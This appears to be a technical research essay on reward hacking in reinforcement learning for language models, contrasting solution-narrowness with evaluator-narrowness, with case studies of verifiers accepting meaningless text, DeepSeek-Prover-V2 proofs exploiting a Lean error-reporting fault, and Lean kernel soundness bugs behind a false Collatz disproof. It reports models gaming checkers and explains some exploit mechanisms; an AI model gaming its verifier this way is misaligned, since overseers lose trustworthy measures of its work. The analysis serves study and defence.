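Proposition 3.4 is trivial for proofs. Suppose distance is the number of changed symbols, and the true reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. Changing one symbol can make a valid proof invalid, so L must be at least 1. Two different files are at least one symbol apart, so δ must also be at least 1 for a close pair to exist. The proposition requires K to be greater than Lδ, so K must be greater than 1. But a checker that returns 0 or 1 never gives two files scores more than 1 apart, so P(S) is zero. The proposition then reduces to the excess loss being at least zero, which is true of every checker, including the Lean kernel that accepted a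 proof of False.

Ackermann and colleagues concede that one could regard the true reward in reasoning tasks as nonzero only for a single answer in a specific format, which would break the premise. They consider it reasonable to measure distance by meaning instead, so that "72" and "The answer is 72" would be close together, while "72" and "73" could be far apart. They suggest that the language model's internal representations might provide such a distance. But someone would have to show that these representations separate right answers from wrong ones, and the training method never computes a distance between answers.

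Gradient regularisation improved accuracy on exact answers even with a rule-based reward, where a program compares the final answer with the correct one. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 52.1% with no penalty to 56.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and from 72.9% to 75.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward's design may partly explain this. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, but following all the formatting rules earned up to 3. Unpenalised training concentrated too much on formatting, while gradient regularisation led to slightly worse formatting but more correct answers.

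On MATH, a harder collection of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.3% accuracy to 57.6% with gradient regularisation and to 54.8% without it. On the hardest group of questions, accuracy without regularisation rose for the first 250 steps and then lost some of the gain, falling from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularisation, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

These results don't support the premise for individual answers, because the penalty concerns changes to the policy's parameters, not to its answers. A model that has learned to multiply will probably still answer "72" after a slight change to its parameters. The policy is then broad even though the answer is narrow, because changing either digit of "72" makes it wrong. So in arithmetic it can be good advice to prefer flat policies, even though it is bad advice to prefer answers with high-scoring neighbours.

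Some policies may also have to be sharp. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of points and varied how tightly the boundary had to fit. Tighter boundaries led to sharper minima even when the networks classified new points perfectly. A task that depends on fine distinctions may have no solution that is both flat and correct.

### Genuine peaks in an incomplete evaluator

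Even when the true reward is smooth, a sharp peak may be a genuine solution. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied the programs and models that check mathematical answers during training. In its tests, over 99% of the answers that rule-based verifiers accepted were correct. But the verifiers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one difficult set of problems. The correct answers they missed were often in an unexpected form.

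An angle of 90° is the same as 0.5π, but a rule-based verifier may accept one and reject the other. The two answers are very close under a distance based on meaning, and their true rewards are equal. They form a sharp pair, and the proxy is wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues' argument predicts. But the proxy's mistake is rejecting the other answer, and the answer on the peak is correct. Treating peaks as exploits would nearly always be wrong with an evaluator of this kind.

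### Broad exploits

Exploits can also be broad, and Huang and colleagues found some that appear to be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a hybrid verifier, in which a rule-based program checked each answer and a language model then reviewed the ones the program rejected. One of the reviewing models had been specially trained in verification, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. At regular intervals, they had GPT-4o regrade the policy's answers, after confirming that its grades agreed closely with those of human annotators.

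After about 450 rounds of training, the reward from the specially trained verifier rose sharply, but GPT-4o's grades did not, and they later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single meaningless symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

A meaningless text of, say, 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50 has 49,000 neighbours that differ from it by one character, and almost all of them are meaningless too. If the verifier is reacting to general properties of the text, most of these neighbours should also pass. Huang and colleagues did not measure this by editing successful texts one character at a time, so we can only infer how broad the exploits are.

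In later tests, they gave many verifiers a range of worthless answers to 471 problems. The specially trained verifier accepted meaningless text in 10.6% of cases and bare symbols in 29.5%. If edited versions of a successful meaningless text did no better than new meaningless text, about a tenth of them would still pass. A verifier that can tell numbers apart would reject all 18 variants of "72", so an optimiser that averaged over nearby answers would prefer the meaningless text to "72".

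Ackermann and colleagues themselves note that if a proxy has flat maxima in the wrong places, gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking, and monitoring the gradient norm could be misleading. They had not seen this happen and knew of no proxy with this property. Huang and colleagues' verifier is a plausible candidate, but they did not measure flatness in the policy's parameters.

There is also a general reason why a successful exploit can look flat. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training objective is flat around a policy when reward variance is low, meaning that the policy's own answers get similar scores. This holds however accurate the reward model is.

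In the simplest case, a policy has one parameter, which controls the probability p of giving an accepted answer. Accepted answers score 1 and the rest score 0. If the parameter sets p through the logistic function, the gradient of the expected score is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the score. The gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The expected score is therefore nearly flat around a policy that gives accepted answers 99% of the time, whether those answers are right or exploit the evaluator.

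The same formula suggests another explanation for the rise in gradient norm that Ackermann and colleagues saw when exploitation began. The gradient increases 25-fold as p goes from 0.01 to 0.5, whether the policy is learning an exploit or a correct method, so a rising gradient may be a sign of any fast change in the policy's behaviour. In their summarisation runs too, the gradient norm rose sharply while the reward was rising quickly.

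These exploits were broad, so a test for narrowness would have missed them, but changing the evaluator revealed them. Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. One of these, with 3 billion parameters, accepted bare symbols in 0.2% of cases and never accepted meaningless text, although several other judges accepted both. When it supplied the reward for a full training run, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

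### Where the argument applies

Image generation comes much closer to meeting the Lipschitz premise. A tiny change to an image's pixels is invisible, so it should hardly change people's opinion of the image. If it changes a reward model's score a lot, the reward model is very probably at fault. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) applies this reasoning to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It measures sharpness as the largest fall in reward that a small change to the image can produce, which makes its test closer to solution-narrowness than one based on parameters.

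Kim and Sim trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against one reward model and used two others as substitutes for human opinion. As training progressed, higher sharpness correlated with lower scores from the other two (−0.802 and −0.669), though any quantity that drifts steadily during training can produce such a correlation. They also intervened by training on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each image instead of the image's own reward. This reduced reward hacking, and the pictures improved according to several reward models.

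The argument needs the Lipschitz premise even in these favourable cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a verifier that stays fixed during training and accepts every correct answer, along with some wrong ones. It compares two worlds with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it runs the same way in both worlds and leaves the same record of answers, scores, parameters and gradients. No method that uses only this record can distinguish the two worlds. The paper concludes that regularisation, which uses only the policy and the verifier, cannot guarantee a reduction in accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

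Ackermann and colleagues can draw a conclusion from gradients because they assume that close answers have similar worth. This assumption adds information about correctness that the record doesn't contain, and so rules out many of the possible worlds. For images, summaries and general helpfulness, where the reward comes from a learned model, the assumption is often roughly true, so sharpness is reasonable evidence that the reward model has made a mistake, though not proof that the highest-scoring answer is an exploit. For proofs and exact answers, with distance measured symbol by symbol, the assumption is false, and a solution isn't suspect just because its neighbours fail. Moya and colleagues don't need the assumption because they check whether some of the accepted answers are actually correct.

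## Narrowness under changes to the evaluator

GPT-4o's regrading exposed the meaningless answers that the specially trained verifier had accepted. To turn this kind of check into a measure, one keeps the solution fixed and counts how many other evaluators would accept it. Let F be an evaluator family. The acceptance rate of a solution x is the probability that an evaluator drawn from F accepts it:

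α(x) = Pr[V(x) = 1], where V is drawn at random from F

A solution x is evaluator-narrow, relative to F, if the given evaluator accepts it but its acceptance rate α(x) is below one half. It is evaluator-broad if α(x) is close to 1. An evaluator that returns no verdict counts as not accepting.

If the 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena's current round all get the same probability, the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 has an acceptance rate of 35/36, or about 97%, and the proof of False has a rate of 1/36, or about 3%. These rates depend on F, just as survival depends on the list of changes. If F gave a probability of 0.6 to the one checker that accepts the proof of False, perhaps because most people used that checker, the proof of False would have a rate of 0.6 and would no longer be evaluator-narrow.

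### Perfect and imperfect families

Suppose every evaluator in F is complete, so it accepts everything that meets the intended criterion, and sound, so it accepts nothing else. Then every genuine solution has an acceptance rate of 1 and every exploit has a rate of 0.

This theorem is less useful than it looks. Evaluators that are all sound and complete give the same verdict on every solution, so anyone who had a family of them could use just one instead. The evaluator that accepted the exploit can't belong to the family, since it is unsound.

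A weaker condition is enough to separate genuine solutions from exploits. Let m(x) be the total probability of the evaluators in F that misjudge x. The acceptance rate is 1 − m(x) if x is genuine and m(x) if it is an exploit, so comparing the rate with one half classifies x correctly whenever m(x) is below one half. Three equally likely checkers could each have a serious bug and still meet this condition, as long as no file triggers more than one of the bugs. An exploit of any one checker would then have an acceptance rate of 1/3.

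The condition has to hold for each solution separately. Suppose three checkers each misjudge one file in a million, and it is the same file for all three. Their average accuracy is excellent, but m(x) is 1 for that file. An optimiser that keeps whatever scores well may find that file.

### The circularity problem

Confirming that m(x) is below one half requires knowing whether x is genuine, which is what the family was supposed to reveal. Choosing a family therefore requires already knowing something about the intended criterion, and real families only approximate an ideal one.

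Files with known answers help exclude bad checkers. A checker that accepts a file known to be invalid is unsound, and whoever runs the test can repair it or leave it out. Without such selection, the acceptance rate means little. For example, adding 36 copies of the arena's dummy program that rejects everything would lower the acceptance rate of the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 to 35/72, just under one half, making the proof evaluator-narrow.

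Formal mathematics partly avoids the circle, because a programmer can write a checker from the published rules without a list of valid proofs. But the rules determine only whether a file proves a particular formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. It stresses that Lean's kernel cannot certify that a formal statement expresses the problem its translator had in mind.

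An early version of one combinatorics problem had contradictory assumptions because of a mistake in the translation. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough to "solve" the problem. Every correct kernel accepts that proof, so its acceptance rate across a family of correct kernels is 1. The proof is still an exploit if the task setter wanted a solution to the original problem. Such defects are not rare. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, including overlapping versions of the same collections, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checks also confirmed a fault mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

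The person submitting the proof can also change what the statement means. Rute (2025) gives a two-line example in *A better Lean checker*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. The first line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication of natural numbers. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0 and proves it by calculation. Lean's standard tools accept the theorem and display it as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is correct to accept it because 1 × 0 is 0, so any other correct kernel would accept it too.

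Rute proposed a tool that compares the submitted theorem with a reference statement that someone else wrote beforehand. This would catch the trick, because the reference uses ordinary addition. But the reference must itself be correct, and Rute recommends inspecting and testing it thoroughly.

Looser criteria have no rule book. If developers build a family of evaluators from reward models trained on annotators' choices, the selection of annotators largely determines which criterion the family applies. If most annotators prefer an authoritative tone, a model that correctly ignores tone will disagree with the others, and an answer that only this model accepts will look like an exploit.

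### The de Bruijn criterion

When mathematicians say they trust a formal proof, they usually mean that any correct checker would accept it, not just that one program did. This idea owes much to Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath system pioneered the checking of proofs by computer. Paulson (2022) writes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that a system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the whole low-level proof, so that an independent program can check it later.

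Paulson takes the definition from Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. They argue that the checking program can be small even if the proof runs to several megabytes, because it only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of logical rules. For example, *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, at several hundred lines of code. Somebody who doubts the original verdict can run a checker they trust more.

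The criterion makes an evaluator family possible because it separates the proof from the program that found it. The proof is a file, the rules are public, and any program that applies those rules correctly belongs in the family. The main alternative is the LCF architecture, in which the prover can create theorems only by calling a small set of trusted functions. This also limits how much code people have to trust, but the prover doesn't need to store the proof, so someone who doubts a theorem may have no proof to run through a different checker.

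*Generative Logic* (2025) describes a prover designed for such doubters. Each run produces human-readable pages, a report from a verifier that shares no code with the prover, and a version of the proofs for the Lean kernel. The verifier is larger than a typical kernel, so its value comes from its independence rather than from being small.

A small checker may still be wrong. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the aim as concentrating trust in code and rules small enough to inspect, because some trust is always necessary. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, includes a concern Robert Pollack raised in 1998 that a checker with short, readable source code is still difficult to trust if its programming language has complicated rules.

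Changes to a kernel can make it worse, as happened with Lean. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean checker, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, developers extended that kernel to improve performance, adding features such as nested data types and built-in access to the fields of records, and some soundness bugs were introduced in the process. The proof of False in the arena relies on both of these features.

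### Ways to build a family

The most direct way to vary a proof checker is to write it again, as several programmers have done for Lean. Old and new releases of one checker are easier to get, but they share most of their code and therefore most of their undiscovered bugs. Running extra checkers takes time. In the discussion that Rute started, Chris Bailey argued that rechecking everything a proof depends on makes sense for a high-profile result, but not inside a training loop.

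Developers can change a reward model by collecting new comparisons from annotators and training it again. They can also retrain it on random samples of the old comparisons, which is cheaper and shows which scores depend on only a few comparisons. Resampling can't correct a bias present throughout the old comparisons, because every retrained model will learn it.

For a test suite, developers can draw new tests. If a program gives wrong output on a fraction q of all possible inputs, it passes n random tests with probability

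α = (1 − q)ⁿ

A program that fails on 5% of inputs has an acceptance rate of about 60% with suites of 10 tests, 36% with 20 tests and 0.6% with 100. It is therefore evaluator-narrow relative to the longer suites but not the shortest ones. A correct program always passes if the expected outputs are right, so these families of suites are complete. They are not sound, because a program that fails on one input in a million would pass 100 random tests 99.99% of the time.

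Another method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, is based on renaming parts of the task whose names shouldn't matter, such as the objects in a logic puzzle. An answer that depends on the original names should then fail, while one that describes the underlying pattern should pass.

### A proof of False that works in only one process

On 22 July 2026, six days before the release that fixed the nested-type bug, Lean's developers issued version 4.32.1 to fix a different kernel bug. A malicious metaprogram could use this bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model (Lean, 2026).

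The fault involved free variables, which stand for things that a proof assumes only temporarily, as in "let n be an even number". A finished declaration should not contain any, because it would then rest on an assumption that nobody has established. According to the notes for the next main version, 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), the kernel already rejected free variables in definitions and theorems, but not in the values of opaque declarations, which are definitions whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

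The exploit works only if the metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, so that the two share memory. It fails against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be deceptive. Comparator checks a proof that Lean has exported, using only the official kernel unless the user adds another. The malformed declaration evidently does not survive the export.

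This is a clear example of evaluator-narrowness. Both checks use the same logical rules and can even use the same kernel. They differ only in how the proof reaches the kernel. An evaluator family for Lean should therefore vary that route as well as the kernel.

The bug was not a great danger, because a malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's process already had blunter ways to get a bad proof accepted, according to Lean. The nested-type bug was a greater danger. According to the Lean Language Reference, an exploit of that bug, which was also behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, could get past comparator.

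Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list fixes for five definite soundness bugs, including these two. Three did not affect people who used comparator, but the other two affected comparator users unless they also used an external checker such as nanoda. Changing the route would thus have blocked exploits of three of the bugs, while blocking exploits of the other two required a change of kernel. Five bugs are far too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that the two kinds of change block different exploits.

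### Proofs that never reached the kernel

An exploit that did not require anyone to write a malicious program appeared in the results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, and a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. They used Lean 4.9.0 for all reported results.

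At least three of DeepSeek's originally claimed proofs were wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify one from miniF2F, a collection of 488 mostly competition-style problems, and two from PutnamBench, a harder collection based on an American university competition. The two PutnamBench proofs came from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the three proofs to a fault in how Lean 4.9.0 reported errors:

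1. The proof uses `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help. The search doesn't finish the proof, so the command fills the gap with a placeholder. It marks the placeholder as belonging to an error that Lean has already reported, although Lean has reported nothing.
2. Another step in the proof contains an error of its own, which involves the levels that Lean uses to organise types. Lean detects this error but suppresses the message, because the message contains the marked placeholder and so looks like a consequence of the earlier error.
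3. The suppressed error still stops Lean from processing the theorem. The theorem never reaches the kernel, and Lean never gets to the stage where it would warn about the gap.

The user therefore sees no errors or warnings. A training program that treats the absence of messages as success gives a reward of 1 for a theorem that Lean has not stored. Zhu reduced the trick to a two-line "proof" of False. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, replied that this was a bad fault in the user interface but not a soundness bug, because no later proof could use the missing theorem.

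Changing the kernel would not have helped. Lean4checker, a tool that reruns the kernel on the theorems Lean has stored, also finished without an error, probably because the false theorem wasn't among them. Other changes to the evaluator did expose the exploit. Since version 4.13.0, Lean has produced the expected messages for the two-line example. Rob Lewis's automatic grader for student homework looks for each theorem by name, and under Lean 4.9.0 it reported this one missing. A variant of the fault remained until developers fixed it for version 4.20.0.

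Zhu suspects that the model found the exploit by chance because it generated so many proofs. One trigger was a library function for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. Ren and colleagues had presented the small model's frequent use of cardinal numbers as an unexpected skill that helped it solve 13 PutnamBench problems the full-sized model could not. Only two PutnamBench solutions are known to depend on the fault, so most of the 13 may well be genuine. But Ren and colleagues could not distinguish a new skill from a new exploit by the benchmark score alone, since either would raise it.

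*Prover Agent* (2025) replaced the interactive Lean interface with Lean's ordinary build command for checking proofs, and added a check related to `apply?`. It also reports that the second version of DeepSeek's paper corrected for the fault. Zhu found that the build command on Lean 4.9.0 also accepted the two-line example, so using that command alone would not have been enough on that version.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examined a proof the small DeepSeek model had written for a 1997 Putnam competition problem. The proof looked like an ordinary induction and compiled on the server, which also scanned the text for the usual sign of a gap. But when the researchers had Lean list the axioms the theorem depended on, the list included the one that stands for a missing proof. They attribute this to the same fault, although in Zhu's examples Lean had not stored the theorem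 at all. Trail of Bits notes that an axiom list also exposes the nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the list includes an extra axiom for trusting Lean's compiler.

Gittis (2025) reports a more extreme result from training a model to prove theorems. The model's score on miniF2F rose to 99.83%, but every proof used the same trick. In the example he posted, Lean's display panel showed no remaining goals, which was enough to earn the reward, but Lean had also underlined the theorem's name in red because the kernel had rejected the proof over a type mismatch. Rewarding only proofs that the kernel accepted would have removed the exploit.

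### Combining the two kinds of narrowness

A solution's survival and its acceptance rate can vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Evaluator-broad | Evaluator-narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution-narrow** | The formal proof that 1 + 1 = 2 | Zhu's two-line "proof" of False |
| **Solution-broad** | A clear and accurate summary of a Reddit post | A program that stores the answers to ten published tests |

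The proof and the summary are both genuine, and most competent readers would approve of the summary even after a small change of wording.

Zhu's example needs both of its lines. Without the call to `apply?`, Lean 4.9.0 reports the type error, and without the type error, it warns about the gap. Later versions of Lean flag the unedited example, so a family that gives most of its probability to those versions rejects it.

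An exploit can be solution-broad because the original tests never run most of its code. Suppose a program has 1,000 lines. The first 20 look up the ten published test inputs in a table and return the stored answers, and the other 980 handle all other inputs badly. Changing a number in one of those 980 lines has no effect on the published tests, so if a number is changed in a line chosen at random, the program still passes at least 98% of the time. But if its output is wrong on 30% of other inputs, it passes ten new random tests only 2.8% of the time.

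In these examples the column separates genuine solutions from exploits and the row does not.

### Two solutions with the same score

Reward models produce scores instead of verdicts, so it is natural to look at how much a solution's score varies over the family. A linear reward model shows how this differs from varying the solution. Suppose each solution has two measurable features, x₁ and x₂, and the model scores it as

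r = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w = (1, 0.5)

The solutions (2, 0) and (0, 4) both score 2 and are equally sensitive to small changes in their features. Moving either solution a distance ε changes its score by at most ε times the length of w, or about 1.12ε. This limit depends only on the weights, so no measure of sharpness based on changes to x can distinguish the two.

The weights are estimates, however. Let the uncertainty in w₁ have a variance of 0.01 and the uncertainty in w₂ a variance of 1, and let the two errors be independent. This could happen if the developers had a hundred informative measurements of the first weight and only one of the second, each with a variance of 1. The variance of a solution's score over the family is then

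Var(r) = 0.01·x₁² + 1·x₂²

The variance is 0.04 for (2, 0) and 16 for (0, 4), so the standard deviations are 0.2 and 4. The second solution gets its whole score from a feature whose value the developers hardly know.

Averaging the score over the family doesn't reveal this, because both averages are still 2. An optimiser also has to account for the spread. If it subtracts one standard deviation from each average, (2, 0) gets 1.8 and (0, 4) gets −2.

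A large spread does not make (0, 4) an exploit. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the pass mark is 1. Then (2, 0) almost always passes, and (0, 4) passes about 60% of the time, which is too often to count as evaluator-narrow. No accepted solution can be evaluator-narrow relative to this family. The family is centred on the current weights, so a solution's scores are symmetric around its current score, and at least half of them reach any pass mark that the current score reaches.

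New information can change this by moving the centre. Suppose further comparisons between answers put w₂ at −0.2 with a variance of 0.01. The solution (0, 4) then has an average score of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so it almost never passes. Sampling from a model's existing uncertainty shows which of its verdicts are poorly supported, while retraining on new data can show that a verdict was wrong.

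Changing the weights can also have the same effect on the score as changing the solution. Raising w₂ by one standard deviation, from 0.5 to 1.5, increases the score of (0, 4) from 2 to 6. Under the original weights, moving the solution 8 units to (0, 12) gives the same score. Raising w₁ by one standard deviation, from 1 to 1.1, increases the score of (2, 0) from 2 to 2.2, which is equivalent to moving the solution 0.2 units to (2.2, 0). A search over small changes to (0, 4) would not reach (0, 12), so it would miss the effect of a plausible error in the weights.

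### Renaming the task or the answer

For renaming, changing the solution and changing the evaluator are equivalent. Suppose boxes A and B are red and contain prizes, while box C is blue and empty. The solution is a rule that predicts which boxes contain prizes. One rule picks the red boxes, and another picks the boxes named A and B. Both are correct for these boxes, but only the colour rule doesn't depend on the names.

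If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, then B and C are red and have prizes, and A is blue and empty. The rule about colour still works, but the rule "A and B" fails because it wrongly includes A and misses C.

The same failure occurs if we leave the task alone and apply the reverse renaming to the rule. A becomes C and B becomes A, so "A and B" becomes "C and A". On the original task, this rule wrongly includes C and misses B, the same two physical boxes that the unchanged rule got wrong in the renamed task. The rule about colour contains no names, so the reverse renaming doesn't change it.

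In general, let J(H, t) be the verdict on a solution H for a task t, and let π be a permutation of the names. Assume that the verdict stays the same when somebody renames the task and the solution together, so that J(πH, πt) = J(H, t). Since H is the same as π(π⁻¹H), it follows that

J(H, πt) = J(π(π⁻¹H), πt) = J(π⁻¹H, t)

Judging H on the renamed task therefore gives the same result as judging the inversely renamed H on the original task, so this change to the evaluator and this change to the solution are the same test. If the evaluator family consists of randomly renamed tasks, and the changes to the solution are the corresponding inverse renamings, then α(x) = σ(x) for every x.

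The equivalence goes further if we allow any change to the solution, however large. For any two evaluators V and V′, where V accepts at least one file and rejects at least one, there is a change g such that V′(x) = V(g(x)) for every file x. The change replaces every file V′ accepts with one that V accepts, and every other file with one that V rejects. Switching from the faulty Lean kernel to the repaired one is therefore the same as keeping the faulty kernel and swapping each exploit for a file the kernel rejects. But nobody could construct this g without already knowing which files are exploits.

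A solution's failure after a change is evidence against it only if the change preserves the meaning of the task and the solution. The slogan that a proof breaks when one alters the proof, and an exploit when one alters the checker, therefore misidentifies the difference between them. Replacing the last numeral in a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 changes what the proof claims, so the altered proof's failure is no evidence against the original. Renaming the boxes preserves the pattern that the rule was supposed to capture, so a rule that fails afterwards did not capture it.

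Renaming the task and the solution together tests the evaluator, just as renaming a variable in a proof does. A language-model judge may change its verdict because it may associate certain names with right answers. If the verdict changes, the assumption behind the equivalence fails for that judge, and at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

Some names carry meaning that a solution can legitimately use. If the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, swapping "Mercury" and "Venus" in the background notes makes the notes false, so a correct answer based on astronomy will contradict them. The test designer has to decide which names are arbitrary based on the intended criterion.

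## Exploits that survive a change of evaluator

An exploit counts against the hypothesis if most evaluators in a reasonable family accept it. It may use a different flaw in each evaluator or one that they share. Sometimes the question itself is mistaken, and the evaluators accept the exploit even though they answer that question correctly.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

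On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof in Lean. It contained none of the placeholders that Lean uses for missing steps. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda accepted it. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported the kernel bug. The Collatz conjecture might be false, so a disproof could be correct, but a proof of False can only mean that the checker is wrong. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and patched releases followed.

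The official kernel lacked a check on unused parameters, a bug that the arena's proof of False also exploits. The old nanoda had that check, but it had a different bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that read one field of a record. A projection includes the name of the record's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. The disproof therefore placed a malformed projection in the position that the official kernel skipped, and nanoda checked the projection but wrongly accepted it.

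Simply joining an exploit of the official kernel to an exploit of nanoda would not have worked, because each checker goes through the whole file and would have rejected the part aimed at the other. A combined exploit needs a false step that every checker accepts, each for its own reason, and two arbitrary bugs may not allow such a step.

Lean4lean also had the official kernel's bug, because its code for this part of Lean is a port of the official code. Suppose an evaluator family had consisted of the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda as they were on 25 July, with equal probabilities. Nanoda would have rejected the disproof, because Jeremy Chen had reported its bug, and a fix was available, a week before Gopinathan's report. The other two would probably have accepted it, for an acceptance rate of 2/3. With nanoda as it was before the fix, the rate would probably have been 1.

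The disproof was therefore not evaluator-narrow relative to three of the best-known Lean checkers. Requiring all three to accept would have stopped it only if the user had updated nanoda, so the Lean Language Reference urged people who check possibly malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda along with Lean.

Paulson responded to the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He declined to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which he helped create. As his title suggests, one reason for such bugs is that the more a kernel does, the more chances there are for a mistake, and Lean's kernel handles complicated data types itself.

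### Was the timing a coincidence?

It is odd that two unrelated bugs, in programs by different people, came to light within about a week of each other and fitted together so well. Kumar believes the timing was coincidental, but he can't rule out that the model he used had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner has proposed that both bugs were discovered because models had become strong enough to find them.

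If the model had read about nanoda's bug, the combined exploit depended on public information about a bug that already had a fix, and anyone relying on a second checker could prevent most exploits of that sort by upgrading promptly. If Breitner is right, a search that can find a bug in one checker can probably find one in the next. The discoveries would then not be independent, even though the bugs would still be unrelated programming mistakes.

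Other discoveries fit Breitner's explanation. Days before the Collatz disproof, Lean's developers had fixed the bug that Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) lists three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that very few soundness bugs had turned up for years before this spike. This evidence doesn't show whether Kumar's model had seen the nanoda report.

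There is also some disagreement about how much of the exploit was the model's idea. A commenter on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that Kumar found the bug himself and used it "cheekily" in launching his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar co-wrote and that has a formal proof of correctness. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. He didn't say which stunts he meant.

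The Collatz disproof is thus weak evidence about what a model will do when a developer trains it to satisfy Lean. It is much stronger as a counterexample, because an exploit can pass several checkers regardless of who thought of it.

### The same mistake in separate programs

People often justify using several checkers by assuming that their authors will make different mistakes. For example, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean kernels in several languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

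A bug that Lean's developers fixed in August 2026 did not fit this assumption. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a proof that some number is less than 5 using 0 as the example equals one using 1. The kernel must therefore stop users from reading the number back out of the proof. Otherwise two equal proofs would yield 0 and 1, so 0 would equal 1, and False would follow.

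To enforce this, the kernel tests whether it is dealing with a proposition before it allows a field to be read. The test simplifies an expression and looks at the result. If the simplification got stuck, the old test returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression, and the kernel skipped the restriction. *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that nanoda, an independent program, also accepted the resulting proof of False. Bailey, nanoda's author, may have followed the official design closely enough to reproduce the mistake, or both programs may have taken the same natural shortcut. The official kernel also had a second copy of the faulty test, which its developers had to correct separately.

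An older bug affected nanoda but not the official kernel. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* preserves a file that defines the natural numbers with a wrong recursion rule and uses that rule to prove False. A correct checker works out the right rules and compares them with those in the file. A checker that accidentally compares the file's rules with themselves will accept any rule. Nanoda accepted this file until a later version fixed the problem.

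The three bugs affect different combinations of checkers:

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on unused parameters | Affected | Not affected | Affected |
| Faulty test for propositions | Affected | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Wrong recursion rules accepted | Not affected | Affected | Gives no verdict |

No bug in the table would get a file past all three programs. But two of the three would have accepted an exploit of the missing check or of the faulty test, while only nanoda would have accepted an exploit of the wrong recursion rules. So whether an exploit is evaluator-narrow depends on which programmers happened to make the same mistake.

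Other recent bugs were easier to catch by changing the checker. The official kernel used to store the results of comparisons between expressions. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it would conclude that a equals c, even where a direct comparison would have failed. Its answer could therefore depend on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent produced two exploits of this behaviour, and nanoda catches both.

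Separately written checkers can also share a flaw if they use the same library. GMP is a widely used library for calculating with very large numbers. According to the August release note, bugs in older versions of GMP can in rare cases make Lean produce false results, which kernels that don't use GMP will catch. A kernel that used the same old version might make the same error, even if it had a different author and was written in a different language.

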